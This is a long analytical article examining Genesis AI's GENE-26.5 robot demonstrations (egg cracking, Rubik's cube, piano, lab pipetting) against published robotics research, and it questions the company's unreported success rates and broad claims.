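Other robots achieve much higher success rates on simpler work. According to Rivière and Denain, warehouse picking robots succeed more than 99% of the time, and a robot from the company DYNA folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours with 99.4% success. Generalist advertises 99% reliability for its GEN-1 model, Ars Technica reports. GENE-26.5's results look more normal for harder skills. Physical Intelligence averaged about 52% on a set of challenges that included unlocking a door with a key. A rate of 50 to 60% on one-handed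 egg cracking is therefore respectable for research but too low for use in a restaurant.

### What an autonomous video can show

One successful run shows that the hands are strong and agile enough for the task and that the model can produce the movements at least once. For cooking, that was already an advance. In February 2026, Rivière and Denain put cooking simple meals in the lowest of their five categories, "early research stage", because robots had performed only parts of the task. In the Zippy demonstrations, people had peeled and cut the ingredients beforehand. Three months after that assessment, Genesis AI's robot chopped a tomato itself and used ordinary tools through a much longer sequence of steps.

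Genesis AI's cooking demonstration did not fully meet Rivière and Denain's standard. They wanted a robot to make a sandwich, a pasta dish and a salad, and then learn similar recipes from fewer than ten demonstrations. Genesis AI's robot made one meal, which required several hundred recorded movement sequences, according to Notebookcheck.

A robot with a low success rate can also produce a good video. If the robot completes the meal only 12% of the time, a team that films 20 full attempts still has a 92% chance of recording at least one success. Those attempts would take 80 minutes of robot time, plus cleaning. To show with 95% confidence that it succeeds at least 95% of the time, the robot would have to cook 59 meals without a failure, which would take nearly four hours of continuous cooking. Genesis AI has not disclosed how many takes it filmed.

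Editing can hide failures within a take as well. In NYU Tandon's *Elon Musk's humanoid robot*, the roboticist Ludovic Righetti criticised an earlier Tesla video because almost every shot lasted only two or three seconds. He said that if he doesn't see a whole task in a single shot, the robot is usually not performing it well, and that roboticists always require uncut footage in scientific papers. A continuous shot rules out hidden repairs between steps, but it doesn't show earlier failed takes or an operator off camera. Viewers have to rely on Genesis AI's word that the robot acted autonomously.

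The video provides little evidence about whether the robot could cook in another kitchen. It might fail if someone moved the salt mill 10 centimetres or replaced the bowl with a taller one. Rivière and Denain advise readers not to assume that a robot can handle new objects or places unless its makers show it doing so. In August 2026, Wang Xingxing, chief executive of the Chinese robot maker Unitree, said that robots across the industry still can't adapt easily to new situations, and that their movements can go wrong in the last few centimetres or millimetres (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). An error of that size is enough to make an egg miss the rim of a bowl.

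A flawless run also doesn't show whether the robot can correct its mistakes. Genesis AI could show more by publishing a long video in which someone moves the ingredients between meals and occasionally nudges the bowl or takes a tool out of the robot's hand.

### Reactions and later cooking robots

Several writers were impressed despite these gaps. Notebookcheck, which reported the low success rates, still ranked the demonstrations among the most impressive examples of fine motor control in robotics. It also said that some Reddit users admired the robot's dexterity, while others doubted that the scenes were genuine.

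The Forbes columnist Koetsier, in *These Robot Hands Can Literally Make You An Egg Scramble Breakfast*, wrote that the film felt like a major moment for robotics, but he called the robots "supposedly" fully autonomous. He also quoted Tyler Habowski, co-founder of the robot-hand company Kyber Labs, who said, "There are literally zero robot hands deployed right now doing routine work." Habowski has a commercial interest in this claim, since Kyber Labs plans to start with cheaper hands in narrow jobs and improve them through use. Koetsier thought Genesis AI's and Kyber Labs' approaches might both be right.

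Genesis AI's next major video featured its complete robot, Eno, in June 2026. Analytics Insight's *Eric Schmidt-Backed Genesis AI Unveils Eno Robot Through New LG CNS Partnership* describes Eno carrying boxes, tidying a home and working in a laboratory, but does not mention cooking. Eric Schmidt said Eno can learn very quickly from a demonstration. Teaching it a new recipe would be a good test of that claim, if Genesis AI reported how many demonstrations and failed meals it took.

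*Chinese Companies Are Unleashing AI-Powered Robo-Chefs* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that Chinese firms also showed several advanced cooking robots at a Beijing conference in August. That month, two robots ran 100 metres faster than Usain Bolt's world record at the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing. The Games were live, so contestants couldn't choose their best take and their failures were public. *The Robots Beat Usain Bolt, Then Met Their Match* (Gil, 2026) reports that robots there had trouble picking up beans with tweezers and opening a jar.

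Cracking eggs doesn't require a human-like hand. In July the startup Cheffy launched a $400 egg machine on Kickstarter. *The Robot Revolution Gets Its Own Juicero* (Dellinger, 2026) reports that Cheffy promises a perfect crack every time and seven ways of cooking the egg, not including scrambling. This is an advertising claim rather than a test result. Still, a machine built for one job can hold every egg in the same place and strike it in the same way. A robot with two human-like hands makes sense only in a kitchen that also needs it to chop, whisk and wipe.

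## Solving a Rubik's cube with two hands

In another part of the May film, two robot hands hold a Rubik's cube in the air and solve it. Genesis AI explains in its research post that a separate solver program, not GENE-26.5, picks the moves. The system turns each move into a language instruction, and the model carries it out.

Genesis AI's press release doesn't mention the solver and says the task requires "high-speed reasoning". The Robot Report repeated that description, so many readers probably concluded that the model itself solved the puzzle.

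Using a solver is normal. *Learning to Solve a Rubik's Cube with a Dexterous Hand* (2019) had already paired one with a simulated robot hand. Mathematicians have proved that any of the cube's roughly 43 quintillion arrangements can be solved in at most 20 moves, counting a half turn as one move, and free software quickly finds solutions close to that length. *Structured Task Solving via Modular Embodied Intelligence* (Fan and Yuan, 2025) reports that the best human speed-solvers make about 50 moves. They make more because their methods favour speed over short solutions. A short solution helps a robot because every turn is another chance to drop or jam the cube.

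### From the cube's state to a finger movement

Genesis AI has not published the details of its system, but one quarter turn probably goes as follows:

1. Cameras record the colours on the cube, and software works out its state. The hands hide some stickers, so the software may have to combine several views or remember earlier turns.
2. The solver calculates a solution. Suppose its first move is R, the standard symbol for a clockwise quarter turn of the right-hand face.
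3. Software translates R into an instruction such as "turn the right face clockwise". If the robot has rotated the whole cube since the last move, the software must also work out which face is now on the right.
4. GENE-26.5 combines the instruction with the camera images and the positions of the hands, and generates a short sequence of arm and finger movements.
5. One hand holds the left and middle layers still. The other grips the right layer and turns it 90 degrees, probably using the wrist for much of the movement.
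6. The turning hand lets go and moves into position for the next turn.

Genesis AI calls the solver's commands "closed-loop", meaning they depend on what has happened to the cube so far. To close the loop after every move, the system has to check the result before issuing the next command. If the layer stopped halfway, the robot has to finish the turn, and if the wrong layer moved, the solver has to calculate a new solution from the cube's actual state.

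If a robot followed a fixed list of moves and missed a single quarter turn, eight of the cube's 20 movable pieces would end up in the wrong places, even if it made every other turn correctly. If it checked the cube after each move, it would only have to repeat the missed turn.

### Why a cube slips and jams

A standard cube is 5.7 centimetres wide, so each layer is 1.9 centimetres thick. In *Benchmarking Robot Manipulation with the Rubik's Cube*, Yang, Lancaster and colleagues (2022) describe how an inaccurate grip can stop a two-armed robot from turning the cube correctly. If the holding hand touches only the outermost layer, the middle layer can turn by accident, and if it touches all three, it blocks the turn. An error of more than half a layer, about 9.5 millimetres, can cause either problem.

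Small errors add up because the robot has to keep changing its grip. Yang and colleagues tested this with the PR2, a general-purpose robot with two arms and simple grippers. At first, the robot located the cube with a camera only at the start and then assumed that every movement had gone exactly as planned. After five turns, its estimate of the cube's position was largely wrong. It once completed 20 turns this way, but it could not complete ten turns five times in a row. When sensors in the grippers measured the cube's position before each new grip, the robot completed 20 turns five times in a row, and 100 turns in a single run of about 37 minutes.

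The cube can also jam. While one face is partly turned, the faces at right angles to it lock. Most cubes tolerate a small misalignment, because the layers snap into line when the next face starts to turn. But if a face on a standard cube stops 5 degrees short, its corners are about 3.5 millimetres out of place. Pushing harder may then twist the whole cube out of the robot's grip. Popular Science's *In blink of an eye, robot sets new Rubik's cube Guinness World Record* reports that even a team with a specialised speed machine jammed its cube on the first attempt, before setting a record on the second.

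A Rubik's cube is easier to solve when it rests on a table. *Solving a Giant Rubik's Cube with a Quadruped Robot* (2026) describes a four-legged robot that turned a giant cube with its feet. When a layer was slightly out of line, the impact of the cube's landing after the next flip usually straightened the layer. Genesis AI's robot holds the cube in the air, so it has to straighten the layers with its hands and support the cube with one hand whenever the other changes its grip.

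### OpenAI's one-handed system

Genesis AI calls OpenAI's Rubik's cube system a key milestone. That system, described in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2019), used a single tendon-driven Shadow Dexterous Hand. As in Genesis AI's system, standard software chose the moves. The researchers found that the hand could turn the top face much more easily than any other, so it flipped the cube to bring each face to the top before turning it.

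The policy learned entirely in simulation, by trial and error. It earned points for bringing the cube closer to the required position and for completing each step, and it lost points for dropping the cube. A simulation never matches a real hand and cube exactly, so the researchers randomised its physics. A policy that worked across many variations had a good chance of working in the real world too. Training began with one version of the simulation. Whenever the policy performed well enough, a program widened the range of some property, such as friction or the size of the cube. By the end, the simulated cubes were between 4.9 and 6.6 centimetres wide, and gravity ranged from about 60% to 140% of its normal strength.

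This took about 13,000 years of simulated experience, whereas GENE-26.5 learned mainly from recordings of people.

OpenAI's hand relied on a lot of outside equipment. Three cameras tracked the position of the cube, and a motion-capture system tracked the fingertips. In the most successful tests, sensors inside the cube reported the angle of each face over Bluetooth. The researchers also tried measuring those angles with cameras alone, after cutting a corner off each centre sticker to make its rotation visible. They ran each version ten times:

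| How the system measured the face angles | Completed at least half the sequence (15 quarter turns) | Completed the full sequence (26 quarter turns) |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors inside the cube | 60% | 20% |
| Cameras only | 20% | 0% |

OpenAI announced in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a robot hand* (2019) that the robot solved the cube 60% of the time, but only 20% of the time for a "maximally difficult" scramble. That description overstated the scramble's difficulty. Akkaya and colleagues used one scramble, drawn at random with official competition software. Its 18 moves included eight half turns, so it came to 26 quarter turns. No cube needs more than 26, but only about three of the 43 quintillion arrangements need that many, so this one almost certainly had a shorter solution. The 20% figure is therefore a better guide to how the hand did with an ordinary, fully scrambled cube, while the 60%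 figure applies to cubes that need only about 15 quarter turns.

Even the 20% figure is rough, because two successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 3% to 56%.

When OpenAI's hand turned the wrong face, it usually turned it back, and when a face stuck, it often changed its grip and tried again. It could still make several turns and flips while wearing a rubber glove or with some fingers tied together. But *Cube Controversy*, a critical commentary on OpenAI's presentation, objected that the robot could do nothing except manipulate the puzzle. Genesis AI's model is more general, since it cooks and pipettes as well as turning the cube.

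### Progress since 2019

The strongest published result with a human-like hand is *FINGR* (Liang, Peng et al., 2026), which came out four months after Genesis AI's film. It used one Sharpa hand and a simpler 2×2×2 cube. The thumb and middle finger hold the cube while the other three fingers push a layer round, let go and return to their starting positions. The policy generates these movements by flow matching, which GENE-26.5 also uses.

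The hand completed 297 of 300 separate turns, or 99%. A basic flow-matching policy completed 79.7%. Giving the policy the cube's position relative to each fingertip raised the rate to 92.7%, and also training it to predict how the contact forces would change and how the layer and fingers would move raised it to 99%. The policy learned its movements from only about 30 minutes of successful turns, which a person demonstrated by remote control.

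Liang and colleagues then tested the system on ten scrambled cubes, and it solved them all in an average of 137 seconds each. Four of the 185 planned turns failed, but the system recovered by checking the cube after each sequence of turns, straightening layers where necessary and calculating new moves. Without those checks, the failures could have prevented up to four of the ten solutions. The task was easier than an ordinary solve because the cube had coded markers for the cameras and the robot used a table to change its grip in nine of the ten solutions.

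Other researchers have shown that a robot can solve a cube without human-like hands, although such hands may make it faster. Fan and Yuan's robot had a single arm with seven joints. A solver chose the moves, and a language model wrote the code that controlled the arm. The robot succeeded 79% of the time without demonstrations. The four-legged robot solved its giant cube in all three attempts, taking eight to nine minutes each time.

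### Whether Genesis AI's robot was the first

Genesis AI wrote that, "to the best of our knowledge", this was the first time a general-purpose two-handed robotic system could solve a Rubik's cube. Several two-armed robots had worked with cubes before.

The oldest example, from 1995, is a Kawasaki robot at a trade show in Detroit. It had two arms with grippers and a video camera, and it solved a cube without resting it on a surface, according to a mailing-list member quoted in Huang's post *Re: Rubik's Robot* (1995). Gizmodo later reported that Baxter, a two-armed factory robot, solved a cube with its standard cameras and arms. In Electronics360's *Dual arm Yaskawa robot solves a 3x3 Rubik's Cube* (2020), a two-armed industrial robot solves a cube for a museum. *Aplicación de un robot colaborativo de dos brazos para resolver el cubo* (2021) presents a cube-solving system built around YuMi,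 another two-armed industrial robot.

| Earlier robot | What it did | Why Genesis AI might exclude it |
|---|---|---|
| Kawasaki, 1995 | Solved a cube in the air | It had grippers, and the account is second-hand |
| Baxter | Solved a cube with standard cameras and arms | It used custom software |
| PR2 | Made 20 turns in five consecutive runs | It followed set sequences and did not solve a scrambled cube |
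| Yaskawa SDA5, 2020 | Solved a standard cube | The system was a museum exhibit |
| YuMi, 2021 | Was part of a system for solving two sizes of cube | The system was specific to cubes |

Whether the claim is true depends mainly on what "general-purpose" means. If the term describes the robot's body, the claim is wrong, because Baxter had two arms and, as Gizmodo pointed out, its makers had not designed it for any specific task. Baxter's custom solving software is not a good reason to exclude it, because Genesis AI's system also depends on a separate solver.

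The claim is much stronger if "general-purpose" means that one learned model controls the robot in many different tasks. None of the five earlier robots is known to have used such a model to turn the cube. The closest project, *Solving Rubik's Cube with Bimanual Robot Hands*, trained an existing robotics foundation model on about 120 remotely controlled episodes. It used a simulated two-layer cube and a simulated humanoid robot with multi-fingered hands.

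GENE-26.5 may therefore be the first general robot model to solve a physical cube with two human-like hands. Genesis AI did not limit its claim to human-like hands or learned models, so the claim is much broader than the company's evidence supports.

### The missing results

Genesis AI did not publish a success rate, an average solving time or the number of moves. Without a success rate, nobody can tell whether its robot is more reliable than OpenAI's hand, which usually failed, or Liang and colleagues' system, which solved every cube. A viewer can time the clip, but one run isn't enough to estimate an average. Liang and colleagues' solving times ranged from 84 to 194 seconds, even with the same hand and cube.

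The number of moves matters because a cube five turns from solved looks thoroughly mixed to most people but is far easier for a robot to solve than one that needs 20. The company also has not explained how its system reads the cube. In OpenAI's tests, sensors inside the cube tripled the success rate on the first half of the sequence.

Yang and colleagues have published a suitable test. It requires an ordinary cube, a table and free software that generates the turns, and nobody may help the robot once it has started. At five seconds a turn, Genesis AI's robot could attempt five runs of 20 turns in less than ten minutes.

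## Playing the piano and the speed of the control system

Genesis AI trained the piano policy separately from GENE-26.5's shared model. It trained the policy in simulation, using human demonstrations to guide reinforcement learning, a method in which a program tries many movements and earns points for good results. In its research post, the company counts the policy as part of the GENE family but calls the performance a "Control Stack Stress Test". It wanted to test whether the control software could make the robot follow fast commands accurately, and to have some fun.

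The company's press release lists playing the piano "at a human level" among the feats that demonstrate GENE-26.5, without mentioning the separate policy. The Robot Report repeated that line, and Mukherjee's *French startup unveils AI model that lets robots cook, play piano* (2026) also attributed the piano playing to the new model. RoboHorizon's *Genesis AI's New Robot Brain Cooks, Plays Piano With One Model* (2026) said the same model did everything without retraining. However, i-SCOOP's *GENE 26.5 by Genesis AI brings dexterous robots into focus* described the piano as a special case with its own policy. The piano clips are therefore evidence about the robot's hardware and control software, but not about how many skills one model can hold.

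### How a policy learns a piece

Genesis AI used a simulated piano based on earlier work, which it does not name. The best-known one comes from Zakka, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *RoboPianist*, who placed two simulated Shadow hands at an 88-key keyboard. RoboPianist never controlled a physical robot, but it shows how such a policy learns:

1. A program converts a digital score into a timetable. For every twentieth of a second, it lists the keys that should be down.
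2. The policy receives the positions of the hands and keys, along with the next part of the timetable, so it can move a hand towards notes that are still to come.
3. It chooses a target angle for each joint.
4. The simulator calculates which keys go down, and a formula awards points.
5. The learning algorithm adjusts the policy so that movements that earned more points become more likely.

Zakka and colleagues repeated this 5 million times for each piece, which amounts to about 69 hours of simulated playing. At each moment, the reward was

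r = r_key + r_finger − 0.005 · r_energy

Half of r_key depends on how far down the right keys are, and the policy receives the other half only if no wrong key sounds. The second term, r_finger, rewards each finger for being close to its next key. The third subtracts points for effort, which discourages jerky movements. For a chord of two notes, r_key works out roughly as follows:

| What the hands do | r_key |
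|---|---|
| Press both right keys and nothing else | 1 |
| Press one right key and nothing else | 0.75 |
| Press both right keys and one wrong key | 0.5 |
| Press both right keys and five wrong keys | 0.5 |
| Press nothing | 0.5 |

The policy receives the same penalty for pressing five wrong keys as for pressing one. Zakka and colleagues found this crucial. When each extra wrong key added to the penalty, a policy early in training scored better by pressing nothing, so it learned to hover above the keyboard.

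The policy also needed to know which finger should play each note. When the researchers withheld this information and rewarded only correct key presses, it learned almost nothing, because random movements of more than 40 joints rarely hit the right keys. They took the fingering from human experts' annotations. Genesis AI's human demonstrations may serve the same purpose, although the company does not explain how it used them. In *Dexterous Robotic Piano Playing at Scale*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) removed the need for annotations with a program that assigns fingers to keys so that the fingertips travel the shortest total distance.

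Researchers usually grade the playing with an F1 score, which combines the share of required notes that the robot plays (R) with the share of the notes it plays that are correct (P). The formula is F1 = 2PR/(P + R). A robot that plays 90 of 100 required notes and adds 30 wrong ones has R = 0.9, P = 0.75 and a score of about 0.82. RoboPianist averaged 0.79 on 12 test pieces. Neither its reward nor its score depended on how loudly each note sounded, so a perfect score would not mean that the robot played expressively.

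Each RoboPianist policy learned one piece. When Zakka and colleagues trained one policy on several pieces by reinforcement learning, its score on Beethoven's *Für Elise* fell from about 0.7 with one piece to almost zero with 16. Chen and colleagues instead trained more than 2,000 single-piece policies, then used their recorded movements to teach one flow-matching model. That model could play nearly a thousand pieces in simulation and scored 0.55 on 100 that it had never practised. A general model can therefore learn many pieces, at least in simulation, but Genesis AI has not shown GENE-26.5 doing so.

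### From the simulator to a real keyboard

A policy that plays well in simulation may hit the wrong keys on a real piano, because a white key is only about 23 millimetres wide and real motors and keys never behave exactly like simulated ones. In *Learning to Play Piano in the Real World* (2025), Zeulner, Crämer and colleagues were the first to run a learned piano policy on a physical robot. They used three fingers of one Allegro hand and fitted narrower fingertips, since the originals were wider than a key. A program compared the hand's real movements with simulated ones and adjusted the simulator to match. During training, they also varied the height of the piano, the friction and the stiffness of the keys. On five simple tunes, the average score fell only from 0.946 in simulation to 0.881 on the real keyboard.

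Playing with two hands proved harder. In *HandelBot*, published two months before Genesis AI's film, Xie, Qi and Sadigh (2026) found that a policy trained only in simulation scored 0.23 on *Twinkle Twinkle* and 0.05 on *Ode to Joy*. The robot's fingers often overshot their keys or pressed so hard that they got stuck. The researchers first shifted each finger sideways wherever it had hit a neighbouring key. A second policy then learned small corrections by practising on the real keyboard for 30 to 60 minutes. This raised the score on *Twinkle Twinkle* to 0.81. The robot still used only three fingers on each hand, and its left hand still had difficulty with fast jumps in *Für Elise*.

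Xie and colleagues also found that the robot did much better when it replayed the movements from the simulator than when the simulated policy reacted to real sensor readings. Genesis AI does not say which method its robot used. Replaying fixed movements would fit the label "autonomous", since nobody controls the robot while it plays. It would also be a reasonable way to test control software, because engineers can compare every commanded movement with the actual one. But the robot could not adjust if the piano moved.

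### The pieces, the tempo and the hour of training

Genesis AI's robot played *Ferris Wheel* and a clip from *Rush E*, a fast novelty piece from the YouTube channel Sheet Music Boss. The company does not identify which passage of *Rush E* the robot played. The difficulty depends on the passage, because some contain more notes at once than ten fingers can play.

Notebookcheck gives the speed as around 130 keystrokes per minute. That is only about two a second, which a beginner could manage, and it hardly fits the press release's description of an "ultra-fast" composition. The figure is more likely beats per minute. At that tempo, with four notes to a beat, a pianist plays nearly nine notes a second, or one every 115 milliseconds.

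Zhou Xian told Business Insider that his team had taught the robot a new song in about an hour, according to Lifeboat Foundation. This is plausible for one piece, although Zeulner and colleagues needed about 3 hours 20 minutes per song, and Zakka and colleagues needed about five hours on a machine that trained up to eight policies at once. Faster computers could account for the difference. Outlook Business reports that the hour involved both human and robot training data, but the research post mentions only simulation and human demonstrations. Genesis AI has not said whether the hour includes recording a pianist or practising on the real robot.

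If each new song takes an hour of training, the robot cannot yet sight-read, which many human pianists can do. The company hasn't published an F1 score or a count of wrong notes, although an electronic keyboard can automatically record every key press and its timing. Xie and colleagues used such recordings to train and grade their robot. Without such data, "human level" could refer to speed, accuracy or expression.

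Speed alone would be weak evidence of human-like skill, because a machine built for the piano can avoid many of the movements a person has to make. Euronews' *Meet the robot with 53 fingers that says human musicians are overrated* (November 2026) featured Teotronico, a robot pianist that can cover far more keys than a person can without moving its hands. Genesis AI's robot has to move its hands to the right part of the keyboard, which makes the piano a demanding test of its arms.

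### From a chosen movement to a motor current

Between the policy and the motors are several layers of software and electronics, which generally work like this:

1. **The policy** chooses where the arms and fingers should go. It does this fairly slowly. Zakka and colleagues got the best results at 20 decisions a second, because 10 made the timing of notes too coarse and 100 made the piece much harder to learn.
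2. **Intermediate software** fills the gaps between those decisions with closely spaced targets, so the robot moves smoothly. Xie and colleagues' policy made 10 decisions a second, and software turned them into 80 targets a second for the hands.
3. **A controller** compares each joint's target with its measured position and calculates how hard the motor should push. Genesis AI's arm controller does this 500 times a second, or every 2 milliseconds.
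4. **The motor drive** converts the required push into electric currents. It uses field-oriented control, which continually adjusts the currents in the motor's windings to suit the angle of its rotor.

Each layer can add delay or error. To reduce both, Genesis AI replaced the arm supplier's controller with its own software. The software sends commands to both arms over a single EtherCAT network, an industrial system that can synchronise the clocks of all connected devices. It runs on a version of Linux designed for precise timing, with some processor cores reserved for the robot. On an ordinary computer, another program might interrupt the controller for 10 milliseconds, causing it to miss five updates.

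The company uses an impedance controller, which makes the arm behave as though a spring and a damper connect it to its target:

F = K(x_target − x) + D(v_target − v)

F is the force that moves the arm, x is its position and v is its speed. K sets the stiffness of the spring and D the strength of the damper. If the software sends only positions and treats the target speed as zero, the damper resists every movement. Ignoring friction, an arm moving steadily then trails its target by D/K seconds. With a stiffness of 1,000 newtons per metre and a damping of 80 newton-seconds per metre, the delay would be 80 milliseconds. If the software also sends the right target speed, the damper no longer resists the movement and this delay disappears. Genesis AI's controller accepts both position and speed targets, which may explain part of its improvement. The company has not published the settings of either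 controller.

### Why human recordings need a faster robot

Teleoperation recordings already compensate for the robot's delay, because the operator soon learns to begin each movement a little early, but glove recordings don't. Suppose an arm trails its commands by 80 milliseconds and copies a glove recording of a person whisking an egg with three back-and-forth strokes a second. The delay is about a quarter of a stroke, so the robot's whisk is near the middle of the bowl when the person's whisk is at the side. With a delay of 9 milliseconds, the robot is less than a thirtieth of a stroke behind.

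Engineers can correct a constant delay by sending every command 80 milliseconds early, since the model already generates a short sequence of future movements. They can also add artificial delays during training. Genesis AI objects that the real delay varies with the arm's position, speed and load, and with whatever the arm is touching, which makes the delay hard to imitate accurately.

On the piano, a constant delay would be harmless if it affected the arm and fingers equally, because the whole piece would just start 80 milliseconds late. But if the arm were 80 milliseconds late and the fingers only 10, the finger could play the wrong note. For example, if the hand moved an octave, about 165 millimetres, in half a second and a finger struck on the way, the hand would be about 23 millimetres short of its place, which is the width of one white key. Such faults are easy to hear in a fast piece,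 which is a good reason to use the piano as a test.

### What Genesis AI measured

Genesis AI published two comparisons between its controller and the arm supplier's default one:

| Test | Supplier's controller | Genesis AI's controller |
|---|---|---|
| Average error while drawing a circle 15 cm wide in 4 seconds | About 20 mm | About 2 mm |
| Delay of one joint moving smoothly back and forth | About 80 ms | 9 ms, or about 3 ms with tuned settings |

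The two results are related because a delay in the arm's movement also causes an error in its position. The circle is about 471 millimetres around, so the arm has to move at about 118 millimetres a second. At that speed, an 80-millisecond delay leaves it about 9 millimetres behind its target, which is less than half of the 20-millimetre error with the supplier's controller. Friction, flexible joints or weak control settings may account for the rest. By the same calculation, a 9-millisecond delay explains about 1 of the 2 millimetres of error that remain with Genesis AI's controller. These are estimates, because the company measured the delay on a single joint and drawing a circle uses several.

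The improvement matters for the piano because an error of 20 millimetres would often put a finger on the neighbouring key. A fingertip 15 millimetres wide can be about 4 millimetres off centre and still fit on a white key. But the arm drew the circle slowly and without sudden changes of direction. The average error can also be low despite brief, larger errors, and one of those is enough to play a wrong note.

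The comparison may overstate the advantage of Genesis AI's software. The company tested the supplier's controller with its default settings, which manufacturers often choose for safety across many uses. The 3-millisecond figure comes from tuned settings, and tuning the supplier's controller too might narrow the gap. Genesis AI does not name the supplier, so others can't check this.

Neither test appears to have involved a load or contact with an object. A heavy frying pan pulls an arm away from its target, and a cutting board pushes back against it. Stiffer settings reduce these errors, but a stiff arm or finger also presses harder on anything in its way. The settings that work best for drawing a circle in the air may therefore be too stiff for handling an egg.

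The measurements also cover only the arms. The piano clips are the best public evidence that the fingers can move quickly and accurately too, but they include no measurements.

The 3 milliseconds that Genesis AI calls "end-to-end" latency covers only the control software and the arm. When an object slips, a camera first has to record the slip and the model has to choose a response. Suppose that the next image arrives after 17 milliseconds on average and the model takes 100. The robot would then begin to respond after about 197 milliseconds with the supplier's controller and about 126 with Genesis AI's. Cutting the arm's delay by almost 90% therefore shortens the robot's reaction time by only about a third. Further improvement would have to come mainly from a faster model, or from touch sensors that let the hand tighten its grip without waiting for the model.

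## Pipetting, wire harnessing and other work tasks

The May film also shows GENE-26.5 doing work that companies pay people to do. The robot pipettes liquid in a laboratory and tapes cables into bundles like those in a car. Zhou Xian gave success rates for the cooking steps, but Genesis AI has published no success rate, cycle time or volume accuracy for these tasks.

### The laboratory sequence

A pipette is a hand-held instrument that draws a set volume of liquid into a disposable plastic tip. According to Genesis AI's research post, the robot uses one to move liquid from a beaker into a tube. It then loads the tube into a centrifuge, a machine that spins samples to separate their contents. The company says the sequence needs millimetre-level precision, but it mentions regrasping only for hanging up the pipette. The other entries in this table follow from the shapes of the objects:

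| Step | What can go wrong | Millimetre accuracy? | Regrasping in the hand? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp the pipette | The thumb cannot reach the plunger | Less important | Only if the first grip is wrong |
| Push it into a tip | The pipette misses, or the tip sits loosely and leaks | Yes | No |
| Transfer the liquid | The tip draws in air or touches the tube's rim | Yes, at the mouth of the tube | No, but the thumb has to work the plunger |
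| Eject the tip | The tip stays on | Less important | The thumb may have to move to another button |
| Screw on a 1 cm cap | The cap goes on crooked and jams | Yes | Yes, after each part-turn |
| Open the centrifuge | The finger misses its small button | Yes | No |
| Put the tube in the rotor | The tube catches on the edge of the hole | Yes | Perhaps, to set the tube's angle |
| Hang up the pipette | The pipette misses the rack and falls | Yes | Yes |

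The cap is about as wide as a fingertip. If the fingers can turn it 90 degrees before they have to regrip, two full turns take eight strokes. The cap has to stay level throughout.

In *LabDex*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how well other models handle such steps. They trained three models to control a robot arm with a multi-fingered hand, using 200 demonstrations per task, and tested each model 50 times on each of 26 laboratory skills. The best was π0.5, an earlier model from Physical Intelligence, which succeeded 57% of the time on average. Its success rate was 92% when placing objects it was already holding, but only 12% on pressing tasks, which involve the same kind of motion that Genesis AI's robot uses to open the centrifuge. The researchers suggest that the lack of touch sensing may explain the low figure for pressing.

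On tasks that combined several skills, π0.5 completed an average of 0.73 skills per attempt. It often failed at the initial grasp or when switching from one skill to the next. If the pipetting clip shows one continuous run, GENE-26.5 completed many more skills than that at least once. But a filmed success is not comparable to an average over 50 attempts, and Tang and colleagues also moved the objects between attempts.

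Small tubes are difficult for robots in general. *Pipette* (2026), which presents a simulated laboratory for robots, describes a robot trying to stand a centrifuge tube on a balance. The hand sometimes knocked the tube over before the fingers closed, or let go at a slight angle and left it in the wrong place. Releasing a tube into a rotor is easier because the hole holds it, but the robot has to find the hole first.

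Genesis AI's description ends with the robot placing one tube in the centrifuge rotor. It doesn't include adding a counterweight or starting the spin. Technicians put a tube of equal weight on the opposite side because an unbalanced rotor shakes and can damage the machine.

### What a hand adds to laboratory machines

Laboratories can pipette accurately without a humanlike hand. Fixed liquid-handling machines carry a row or block of pipettes on rails above a tray of samples, and motors drive the plungers. Smaller laboratories can use jigs, which are holders or mechanisms built for a single task. *Robotic System for Chemical Experiment Automation with Dual Demonstration* (2025) describes open-source jigs, with 3D-printable parts, that dispense very small volumes with high precision.

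Tang and colleagues point out that laboratory automation often depends on predefined procedures, custom hardware and workstations built for one task. Someone may still have to cap the tubes, carry them to a centrifuge and bring them back. A robot hand could do these steps with the laboratory's existing equipment. It suits procedures that change every week, but a laboratory running the same test on thousands of samples would probably still prefer a dedicated pipetting machine.

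Pei recommends saving dexterous hands for steps that need them, and pairing one with a second hand that can quickly change tools. Some pipetting doesn't need a dexterous hand. In *XRoboToolKit-T* (2026), a person remotely controlled a robot that used either a two-fingered gripper or a dexterous hand to transfer liquid with a rubber-bulb pipette. The pipette's storage slot left about a millimetre on each side of its 1.4-centimetre-wide tube. A gripper can squeeze a rubber bulb, but an ordinary laboratory pipette has a plunger, so some fingers have to hold the pipette while the thumb presses the plunger.

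The way the plunger is moved also affects the volume. On a typical manual pipette, the user presses the plunger to a first stop with the thumb, dips the tip and slowly releases. Pressing past that stop before dipping draws up too much liquid, and releasing too fast can draw in air. Genesis AI has not said whether the robot used a manual pipette or an electronic one, which would control the plunger movement automatically.

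*GAMORA* (2025) does report pipetting accuracy. The robot arm it describes, designed for hazardous materials, dispensed within 0.1 millilitres of a 1-millilitre target, and 95% of the transfers fell within the range its developers considered acceptable. A 10% error would be too large for many tests. The international pipette standard, ISO 8655, allows a 1-millilitre pipette an average error of only 0.008 millilitres at full volume.

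A camera can't easily detect such small errors. Pei therefore recommends checking doses with another sensor, such as a scale, instead of leaving them to the policy. One millilitre of water weighs about a gram, so a balance that reads to the nearest milligram can detect an error of about 0.001 millilitres. Genesis AI could weigh the tube before and after 100 transfers and publish the results.

### Eno's laboratory demonstration

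In June 2026 a Forbes reporter saw Genesis AI's complete robot, Eno, do similar work in San Carlos. According to Humanoid.guide's summary of the visit, *Genesis AI unveils Eno, a headless humanoid with dexterous hands*, Eno transferred liquid between its two arms, capped a tube and put it into a centrifuge. The team told Forbes that it had not modified the laboratory equipment.

This is better evidence than the May film because a journalist watched the robot in person, so the company could not pick its best take afterwards, and because Eno used Genesis AI's own hands, unlike the robot in the film. It was still a private demonstration of tasks that the company chose. Humanoid.guide gives no number of attempts or measured volumes, and calls for validation outside curated demonstrations. Genesis AI's *Meet Eno* (2026) claims "millimeter precision" for the robot but gives no measurements.

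### Why people still assemble wire harnesses

A car's wire harness is an organised bundle of cables that carries power and signals between its parts. Workers usually assemble harnesses by hand, following printed diagrams, and *An Integrated Digital Platform for Wiring Harness Testing* (2026) calls the work slow and error-prone, especially when designs change often. The work is also physically demanding, and *Simulation tests of wire harness assembly tasks supported by collaborative robots* reports that demand for electrified products is increasing the workload and raising concerns about workers' health.

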